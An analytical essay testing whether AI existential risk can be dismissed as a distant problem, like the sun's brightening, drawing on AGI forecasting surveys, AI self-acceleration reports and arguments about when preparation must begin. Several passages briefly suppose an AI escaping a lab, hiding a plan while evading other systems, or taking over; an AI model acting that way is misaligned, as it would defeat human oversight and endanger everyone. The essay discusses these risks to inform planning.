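# Distant dangers and present benefits in the public debate about AI

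## The argument that a distant danger is a problem for future people

The sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, but that day is so distant that hardly anyone thinks people alive today should work on the problem. In the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI), some people reason the same way about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work. They may grant that such systems could one day cause an existential catastrophe (an event that kills all of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), but they leave that danger to later generations while treating the benefits of AI as a matter for today.

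The comparison with the sun is a common form of argument with no canonical author, and prominent computer scientists have used similar arguments. How well it applies to AI depends on why it is reasonable to ignore the danger from the sun. Part of the reason is that astronomers can estimate how far off that danger is.

### How the sun will end life on Earth

The sun is too light to explode as a supernova. It has only about a tenth of the mass a star needs to end as a neutron star, the dense object that some supernovae leave behind (Frazier, NASA, *Why the Sun Won't Become a Black Hole*). In about 5 billion years it will begin to run out of hydrogen in its core, then swell into a red giant and later shrink to a white dwarf, a small remnant that glows with leftover heat. In the model from *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited* (Schröder and Smith, 2008), the red giant phase peaks 7.59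 billion years from now, when the sun will have 256 times its present radius and about 2,700 times its present brightness.

A star of that size would reach past the Earth's present orbit, but astronomers still disagree about whether it will swallow the planet. As the sun swells it sheds mass, so its gravity weakens and the Earth drifts outwards. But the Earth also raises a tidal bulge on the sun's surface, which drags the planet inwards. Schröder and Smith concluded that the drag is the stronger effect and the Earth will fall into the sun. Esseldeurs, Mathis and Decin (2026), in *The fate of Earth during the Sun's giant phases*, used newer calculations in which the drag is weaker, and concluded that the Earth will probably survive. They call the outcome uncertain because nobody knows how fast the ageing sun will lose mass. For L2 Pup, an old star that started with almost exactly the sun's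 mass, the two available estimates of the loss differ by a factor of about eighty.

For living things this hardly matters, because the oceans will be gone long before then. On Schröder and Smith's figures, the sun will brighten by about 10% over the next billion years. Warmer seas evaporate faster, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so the extra vapour warms the seas further. Above a critical amount of sunlight, this loop continues until the oceans have evaporated, which climate scientists call a runaway greenhouse. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) also describes a slower route, in which vapour builds up in the stratosphere and the water escapes to space before the runaway begins.

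The dates vary across the climate models that Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) compare in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*. The runaway greenhouse effect starts about 1.1 billion years from now in one three-dimensional model and about 2.2 billion years from now in another. In an early and much simpler model, the slower loss of water to space begins at about 1.5 billion years. Losing all the water takes longer. *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019) estimates that an Earth-like planet would lose its whole ocean within about 2.84 billion years.

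Plants may die out somewhat earlier, either from lack of carbon dioxide or from heat. If warm rain weathers rock much faster, the reaction removes carbon dioxide from the air, which keeps the planet cool but starves the plants. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations, this happens between 1.35 and 1.84 billion years from now. If warmth barely affects weathering, the carbon dioxide stays in the air and heat kills the plants between 1.68 and 1.87 billion years from now. Both cases are deliberately extreme, and the 1.84-billion-year date assumes that some plants can live on a tenth of the carbon dioxide usually taken as the minimum, which Haqq-Misra and Wolf propose only tentatively.

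The timing of the oceans' loss is uncertain by a factor of two, and the Earth's final fate is unknown. The Sun's steady brightening, which drives these changes, is much more certain. Even the earliest estimated date for the loss of the oceans is more than forty million generations away, at 25 years per generation, and no plausible correction to the models would bring it near the present.

### Why almost nobody works on it

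In *Why I Am Not a Christian*, Russell (1927) told his audience that life on Earth would die out as the solar system decayed. Some people say they could not go on living if they believed that, but Russell dismissed this in passing as nonsense: "Nobody really worries much about what is going to happen millions of years hence." This is hard to dispute as a description of how people feel, but Russell did not say whether they would be right to neglect a danger that they could do something about.

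Edmonds (2025) gives two possible reasons in *Thought experiment 13*: the calamity is very distant, and we assume that human ingenuity will have found a fix by then. The assumption has some basis. Haqq-Misra and Wolf list remedies that a later civilisation might use, including reflective particles in the stratosphere, sunshades in space, changing the Earth's orbit and removing mass from the sun. Nobody can do the last two today, but humanity has a billion years to learn how.

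The distance of a danger and the expectation that it will be fixed are separate reasons for not worrying about it, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives grounds for doubting that distance is enough on its own. In *Woody Allen, P.D. James, and Bernard Williams walk into a philosophy book…*, he discusses a scene from the film *Annie Hall* in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. A doctor assures him that this is billions of years off. Scheffler says the scene is funny because the end is so remote, but that Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after his own natural death.

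Scheffler also discusses the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. The last generation can live out a normal lifespan, and the only loss is that no one comes after them. Scheffler expects that we would still be horrified. His evidence is imagined reactions, and people may predict their own reactions badly, but if he is right, we care about some of what happens after our deaths. In a 2013 interview with Central Florida Public Media, *A Philosopher's Afterlife*, he called it "an interesting question" why extinction in billions of years leaves us so much calmer than extinction soon.

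### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument that a danger is a problem for future people has four premises:

1. Distance: the harm falls after everyone now alive is dead.
2. Time to spare: later people can deal with it in time, and better than we can.
3. Independence: nothing done now makes it worse or closes off a remedy.
4. Lesser weight: harm to later people counts for less now.

Distance certainly holds for the sun. Time to spare is about as secure as a claim about the far future can be, since a century of complete neglect would use up roughly a ten-millionth of the time available. Independence holds too, since no law or invention of this century will change the rate at which the sun burns hydrogen. The one qualification is that humanity might destroy itself before it can build the sunshade, but that is a reason to work on whatever might destroy humanity sooner, rather than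 on the sun.

Lesser weight is different, because the case of the sun does not support it. Someone who believes that a death in a billion years is exactly as bad as a death tomorrow can still do nothing about the sun, on the grounds that work done now would add nothing to what later people can do for themselves. The first three premises are enough to explain our calm about the sun, so that calm is not proof that we care less about the distant future, though people sometimes take it as such.

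The argument therefore has two versions, and people switch between them. The practical version says that later people will handle the danger better, and it rests on Distance, Time to spare and Independence. The moral version says that harm to later people matters less, and only this version needs Lesser weight. (Economists quantify such a reduction when they discount future costs by a fixed percentage a year.) Suppose astronomers found an object that would strike the Earth in 2300 and that only people alive this century could deflect. Distance would still hold, but Time to spare would not, so the practical version would fail. Anyone who still wanted to do nothing would have to say that the people of 2300 count for so much less that saving them is not worth the cost.

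In Scientific American's *What Will We Do When the Sun Gets Too Hot*, the astronomer Avi Loeb argues the other side, treating the sun's future as a reason to start leaving the Earth. He suggests spraying particles into the stratosphere to deal with the loss of the oceans, and building a vast artificial habitat that could change its distance from the sun during the red giant phase. In the longer run he wants copies of the Earth's plants, animals and people around other stars, so that no single disaster could end them all. But a deadline a billion years off gives nobody a reason to begin this century. Any urgency in Loeb's case comes from nearer dangers, and he says he expects civilisation to disappear through "self-inflicted wounds" long before the sun becomes a threat. He bases that partly on the silence from other planets, which is weak evidence because nobody knows how often civilisations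 arise.

### The argument applied to AI

The best-known comparison in the AI debate that resembles the one about the sun comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught at Stanford and built AI at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. "Hundreds of years from now", he said, people might have settled Mars, and crowding and pollution there might be killing them. He imagined a critic asking how he could not care about those deaths, and answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He said that AI that turns evil might come in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but that he did not know.

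Ng's argument is almost purely the practical version. He said that nobody could usefully work on preventing the Martians' deaths yet, not that those deaths would matter less. He also gave a technical reason for thinking the danger distant. Translation programs of the time had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated much worse, so he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Part of his answer concerned sentience, which is a separate matter from advanced AI, since a system might outperform skilled people without being conscious.

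Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where he explicitly contrasted the distant danger with present benefits. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he looked forward to safer roads and real-time translation, but also predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years". He thus treated lost jobs as a near-term harm and killer robots as a distant one. He said he did not object to other people starting committees on killer robots, but he did not want to sit on one.

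Other writers rely on Time to spare more openly. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the worry about AI far more capable than people, describes a slow scenario in which AI reaches average human ability around 2070 and people then work with it as equals for fifty years. It concedes that there would be little point in planning now for that scenario, because the people of 2070 will have so many more resources, but it goes on to discuss faster ones. An essay in the magazine Noema supposes that a "general superintelligence" does arrive, a system better than humans at almost any cognitive task, which advanced AI need not be. It argues that any route from there to extinction passes a series of checkpoints, which would show when the danger had become pressing enough to take priority. This is a reason to wait only if the checkpoints give enough warning to act.

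The Mars comparison has a weakness that the sun comparison does not share. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI* objects that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. It adds that Ng's example is persuasive partly because anyone is unlikely to move billions of people to Mars at all. A listener may laugh because the crowding is far off or because it will never happen. The premise of Independence also requires a separate argument for AI, because AI developers are working on the technology in question, whereas nobody today is making the sun brighter.

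### Three meanings of "treated differently"

The complaint that people treat distant dangers differently can mean three things. They may give the harm less weight, so that a death in two hundred years counts for less than a death now. They may think the harm less probable. Or they may give it less money, research and political attention, whatever weight and probability they assign it. The brightening of the sun gets almost none of these, although it is virtually certain, and this can be justified without giving its victims less weight. Ng never denied that future people matter as much as present ones, so a critic who tells him they do has not answered his argument.

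Ng later made a different argument. When a group of prominent scientists declared that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, he replied in a letter, *Existential Risk?*, that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He weighed that worry against the lives that AI was already saving through better healthcare and safer cars, and the letter did not argue that the danger was hundreds of years away. He promised to talk to people who disagreed. By the time he wrote to the Insight Forum, a series of meetings on AI at the US Senate, he had spoken to many of them and still saw no plausible path to extinction.

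The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* puts illustrative numbers on his doubt. For AI to wipe out humanity within a century, Ng reasons, a leading system would have to adopt a goal that involves doing so (a chance below 1 in 1,000), other AI systems would have to fail to stop it (below 1 in 100), and it would have to gain the means, such as nuclear weapons (below 1 in 100). Multiplied together:

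1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000 per century

At that rate, he adds, the expected wait for AI to cause extinction would be about a billion years. He calls the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. But multiplying the chances is valid only if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. A system able to form such a plan and hide it might also be unusually good at evading other systems and getting weapons, in which case the second and third chances would be higher than they look when estimated separately.

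The billion years matches the earliest estimates for the loss of the oceans, but that loss will come at a roughly predictable time, and there is no chance that the sun will boil them away this century. Ng's figure is an average wait for an event that, on his assumptions, is as likely in this century as in any other. If it came this century, it would kill people who are alive now. Such a chance may well deserve little attention because it is small, but it is not a problem only for future people. The size of any error in the estimate would also matter a great deal, since a chance 100,000 times higher would be 1% within the century.

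Ng also writes in his statement that Congress and the White House have limited attention to give AI, and that fear of catastrophe may distract them from AI products that are already risky. Still, he asked for more funding so that government agencies could work out how likely the various catastrophes are. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues similarly in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* He says that he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs, and that there are real problems to tackle in the meantime. As with the Mars example, the scenario is both remote and improbable, so it is hard to tell whether its remoteness or its improbability is meant to persuade.

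The argument was still current in September 2026, in a week when a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had resigned and warned that laboratories were building machines people could not control. *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times article by Broad and Metz, quotes Oren Etzioni, a University of Washington professor who was the first head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. "We are very far away," he said. He compared an AI that escapes the lab and kills millions with a virus that does the same, and found the virus clearly more worrying. The comparison ranks the two dangers by how much they should worry people today, and millions of deaths would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Only "very far away" is about time, and the article doesn't quote him giving a number of years. Ng's estimate of hundreds of years would put the danger beyond the lifetime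 of anyone now alive. If Etzioni means twenty or thirty years, most people now alive could expect to see it, and Distance, the premise least in doubt for the sun, would be false for AI.

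## How far off advanced AI is

Distance requires that the harm come after everyone now alive has died. Some children born this year will live past 2100, so anyone who applies the premise to AI has to be confident that AI will cause no catastrophe this century. Thinking that a catastrophe will probably come later is not enough, nor is pointing out that nobody knows when one will come.

### A date and a spread of dates

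Scientists can use physics to estimate when the oceans will be lost, and even the earliest estimate lies far beyond any human life. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Researchers do not know how much computing power advanced AI needs, or whether today's methods can produce it. Forecasters therefore extrapolate trends or ask experts, which gives them a spread of probabilities over many years. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster whose median is 2050 may see a one in four chance that advanced AI arrives by 2039, though people often read the median as a prediction that it will arrive in 2050. For Distance, the early part of the spread matters most, just as the earliest estimate for the oceans matters more than the average one.

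### What the surveys say

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), conducted in April and May 2026. The panel included AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting other events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a stricter standard than the one for advanced AI, which only has to match skilled people in most intellectual work, so advanced AI should arrive no later than AGI.

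The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does come, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the two answers gives the overall chance by each date:

0.80 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039

0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050

0.80 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065

A person who is 30 today will be 43, 54 and 69 in those years. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median of 2047.

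The multiplication is only approximate, because the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 30%, 90% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real survey, and they multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 28.5%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 28.5%. Other sets of answers can give a median above 40%.

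The institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after AGI first exists. The institute revised an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, because it had blurred this kind of distinction by presenting predictions of other panellists' views as plain probabilities.

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. It collected the answers in December 2024, so they predate nearly two years of progress. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. This definition is broader than that of advanced AI because it includes physical work. Only 10% of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks staff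 at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the even-odds date was 2098. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap between the two dates suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. The later date is the best survey evidence for Distance, but it is within the lifetime of many people now alive, since a child born this year will be 72. The date has also moved closer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 round, put it at 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier.

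Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, expect AI sooner. In August 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, with a 25% chance of a date before late November 2027 and a 25% chance of one after December 2041. A copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026 showed a median of September 2032. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus rules, one of the tests is a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person. Passing that test is not the same as doing most intellectual work. People who choose to forecast AI on a website may also be more interested in it than most people are.

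### The forecasts for 2027 and 2028

AI companies have set closer targets. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That date is a goal rather than a forecast, and a company competing for investors and staff has reasons to choose an ambitious one. An automated AI researcher is also narrower than advanced AI, since it might not help with other work, such as law.

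The milestone matters because such a system could help build its successor, which could build the next one even faster. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The researchers disagreed about when it would happen, and those in academia were more sceptical of explosive progress than those at companies. The company researchers can see unreleased systems, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to take jobs at AI companies.

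The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this milestone very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Roughly, this means a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, which would more than meet the definition of advanced AI.

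Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had examined Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Measured by an index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

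METR was much less certain than the forecasters who relied on its report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's caveats: the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The figure could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's staff disagreed about parts of the conclusion.

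Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Most gave dates in 2027, while extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic and would all be skewed if that data gave a misleading picture of the company. The staff reports are especially doubtful. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, but METR found that the company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast.

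The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility, but he also thinks anyone who gives it no meaningful chance is making a mistake. The Distance argument fails whether the date is 2027 or 2032, though the difference matters a great deal for when work on the danger has to start.

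### The case for a slower arrival

The most developed argument for slow change is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that capabilities, applications and adoption advance at different speeds. A new model may bring a new capability overnight, but companies then have to build reliable products on it, and people and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from those products. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how work moved through them.

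Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption also slows the growth of AI's capabilities, because much of what a job requires is not written down, and developers can learn it only by using AI systems on the job. A self-driving car, for example, has to be fairly safe before it can drive enough to become very safe. An AI that automates its own research would still face this limit outside the laboratory.

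Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, similarly said in January 2026 that AI would need many more practical skills for the AI Futures Project's original scenario to come true, and that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay complete social change. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports his remarks in Romanian. Test scores can hide a lack of practical skills. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

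Two AI researchers give technical reasons for expecting delay. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because predicting text does not give a system the understanding of the physical world that it needs to plan. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI agents still lacked basic abilities, such as continuing to learn from what they do. His estimate of around 2035 is well before the Forecasting Research Institute's median, although people often cite him as a sceptic.

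LeCun's argument is about methods, and it implies a late date only if the missing method is hard to find. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, using a definition of AGI close to that of advanced AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% therefore held both views, so they either expected the breakthrough soon or thought it had already happened. The poll was small, and 22% thought AGI already existed, which shows how loosely people use the term.

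The normal-technology account is a serious reason to doubt that society will change completely by 2030. It gives less support to Distance, because the gradual change it describes takes decades rather than centuries. It also applies better to some dangers than to others. Slow adoption would delay mass unemployment, which requires millions of employers to buy and use AI, but a system that escaped from a laboratory could do harm without being widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that intelligence is not the same as power, and that AI becomes powerful only as people give it control of important things, which they can do gradually and reverse. This is an argument that people can keep AI under control, and it would be just as relevant if advanced AI arrived next year.

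### How earlier forecasts turned out

In recent years, forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute's newer panel may also be underestimating progress. In spring 2026 its experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

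Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well. However, 18 months is a short test, and forecasters who expected the most progress look better when they are judged on a period of unusually rapid progress.

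AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. Of the five famous predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about the Olympiad gold medal came true. Radiologists did not become obsolete, AI did not write 90% of code by 2025, agents did not join the workforce that year, and no AI was smarter than every human by the end of it. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its failure rate cannot represent forecasters in general. Its misses also differ from those that Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute describe. Most were about AI changing how people work, while the tournament's forecasters underestimated performance on a test. Narayanan and Kapoor's account would predict roughly this pattern.

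The AI Futures Project has been wrong in both directions. Its April 2025 scenario had AI fully automating coding in 2027. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) pushed that milestone back by about three to five years, partly because the group had come to expect less help from AI in the research leading up to it. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought it forward again, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median moving from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November the group expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. The group publishes its changes of mind, which many forecasters do not, but swings of several years within twelve months are a reason not to plan around any single date.

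Errors of this size would invalidate a forecast of 2027, but the Distance premise holds only if the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is too early by more than half a century. When expert panels have been wrong recently, they have mostly predicted dates that were too late.

### From a capability to a catastrophe

All these forecasts are of when AI will gain a capability, which may never lead to a catastrophe. AI Impacts asked about catastrophe separately, without setting a deadline. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Most respondents thought such a disaster would probably never happen, so the survey's date of 2042 should not be read as the year in which they expected one.

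Some forecasters put dates on the catastrophe itself. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, September 2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November, according to Mowshowitz, Christiano was saying that AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself thinks it is realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control during 2027.

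The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60–80%. Others thought the chance was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

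A sceptic can accept an early date for advanced AI and still think a catastrophe very unlikely, but that does not support Distance, which is a claim about when the harm would happen if it happened at all. If advanced AI arrives early, Distance can be true only if there is a long delay between the capability and the harm. Such a delay is possible, because people might hand decisions to AI so gradually that they lost control of their future only after a century or more. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" complains that some people who warn of humanity losing control mean a gradual process of this kind, while others mean extinction. But anyone who relies on such a delay has to explain what would cause it and why it would last until everyone now alive is dead.

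## When work on a future danger has to begin

A forecast of when a danger will arrive does not settle when people should start preparing for it, because that also depends on how long the preparation takes. This is the lead time. To be ready before the danger arrives, people must start no later than:

arrival date − lead time − margin

The margin allows for errors in the other two figures and for work that overruns, as large projects usually do. There is time to spare while this date is well ahead. Once it has passed, later people can no longer count on being ready in time, even if the danger is still decades away.

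### A known date and an uncertain one

One remedy for the brightening of the sun is detailed enough to give a rough lead time. Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams (2001), in *Astronomical engineering*, proposed moving the Earth outwards. A large asteroid or icy body would pass just in front of the planet, giving it a little energy by pulling it forward, then swing past Jupiter to regain that energy. Moving the Earth to one and a half times its present distance from the sun would keep it comfortable for about six billion years. This would take roughly a million passes, or one every 6,000 years on average.

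The oceans are in danger much sooner than that. On the paper's figures, the sun will be 11% brighter in about 1.1 billion years, enough to start the loss of water. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so moving the Earth about 5% further out would cancel the increase. At the energy gain per pass that Korycansky and colleagues calculate, that takes roughly 140,000 passes:

140,000 × 6,000 years = 840 million years

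1,100 million − 840 million = 260 million years

Even with this very slow method, people could wait 260 million years before starting. A margin of 100 million years would reduce that to 160 million, and more frequent passes or a sunshade would allow a later start. The preparation takes up most of the billion years, so work on a distant danger can have to begin long before the danger arrives. But nobody alive today needs to do anything, and the job is better left to people with more practice. Each pass has to happen within 10 to 100 seconds of its planned time, and Korycansky and colleagues warn that a collision would kill everything on the surface down to the bacteria.

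AI has no known arrival date to put into the formula. Forecasters have only a spread of dates, so anyone using the formula has to decide how much risk of being late to accept. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of arriving within eight years, a 25% chance within 15 years and a 50% chance within 30 years, and that preparation takes ten years. A planner who uses the median will start in 20 years, finish in 30, and have an even chance of being too late. One who accepts a 25% risk has to start in five years. For a 10% risk, the formula gives:

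8 − 10 = −2

Even with no safety margin, the work should have started two years ago. Starting today is still worthwhile, because the work will finish in time in nearly 90% of cases. People can also try to shorten the lead time by spending more, or settle for partial preparation. If people are creating the danger, they can delay it.

The formula does not show that a danger is worth preparing for. If the harm is small or recoverable, a planner may reasonably accept a high risk of being late. An existential catastrophe allows no second attempt, which is a reason to plan for the early dates in the forecast.

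Nobody knows how long it will take to prepare for advanced AI, but the growth of one field gives some idea. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance and Ord did not know what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work in it. If the necessary preparation also takes a decade, work begun in 2026 would finish in 2036. Ord gives a 20% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI able to take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, will arrive within five years, and his median is 2038. His figures therefore imply a 20% to 50% chance that it will arrive before the work is finished. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected a later arrival, in effect giving a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Even on their forecast, a decade of preparation would have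 to start by 2029 to keep the risk of finishing too late to one in five.

Ord compares officials who choose whichever forecast suits them to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. The mayor hears that the volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts also consider it credible that it won't.

### The case for waiting

Early work on a future danger is often less useful than later work. One reason is what Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to judge its form, its likelihood and the best way to prevent it. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that AI was not the greatest danger, that policy mattered more than technical work, or that mainstream AI researchers would have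 solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Later researchers may also have more money and better tools. For example, researchers in 2014 could not test safety methods on large language models like today's because none existed.

This is a strong argument for Time to spare, but it applies much less to some kinds of work. Finding out that a whole field is heading in the wrong direction saves more effort in its first year than in its twentieth. A person who gains skills or political influence early has longer to use them. Ord estimated that an hour spent recruiting people at the start of a movement could yield a hundred hours of work later. Money, influence and committed people also remain useful if the danger turns out to differ from the one the movement's founders expected.

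Direct research sometimes has to start early too, because some of it must be done in sequence. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many workers they have. Ord was less sure how much this matters. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, which might not make up for the risk of working on the wrong problem.

In 2014 he recommended roughly a decade of general preparation, followed by more direct research in the decades after that. He took his dates from a survey whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040. That decade is now over, so direct work is due by his own timetable. The argument from nearsightedness has also weakened, since researchers can now experiment on systems much closer to the ones they are worried about.

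Planning around the median forecast for AI's arrival neglects the chance that it comes early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that this chance deserves more work than its probability alone would suggest. If AI comes in ten years, only people already working on making it safe can help, so each of them makes a larger difference than if it comes in fifty, when many more people will have had time to work on the problem.

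He compared extra work on "soon" scenarios, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with extra work on "later" ones, in which it arrives in the following 50. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he reasoned, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. One more researcher therefore adds half as much to a problem that will receive twice as much work. The value of soon work relative to later work is the product of three ratios:

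- how likely the soon scenario is, compared with the later one;
- how relevant today's work is to the soon scenario, compared with the later one;
- how much work the later problem will receive in total, compared with the soon one.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and took the median for each ratio:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

On these figures, the scenario in which the danger comes soon was less than a quarter as likely, but an extra unit of work on it was worth about three times as much.

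The calculation assumes that work done now does not attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's other model makes the opposite assumption, so that a 1% increase in the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher ever after. This favours the later scenario, because the increase has longer to grow. The result then depends on the relative likelihood of the two scenarios and on how much work each has already received, which the researchers put at three times as much for the later one:

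0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Work on the later scenario is then about one and a half times as valuable.

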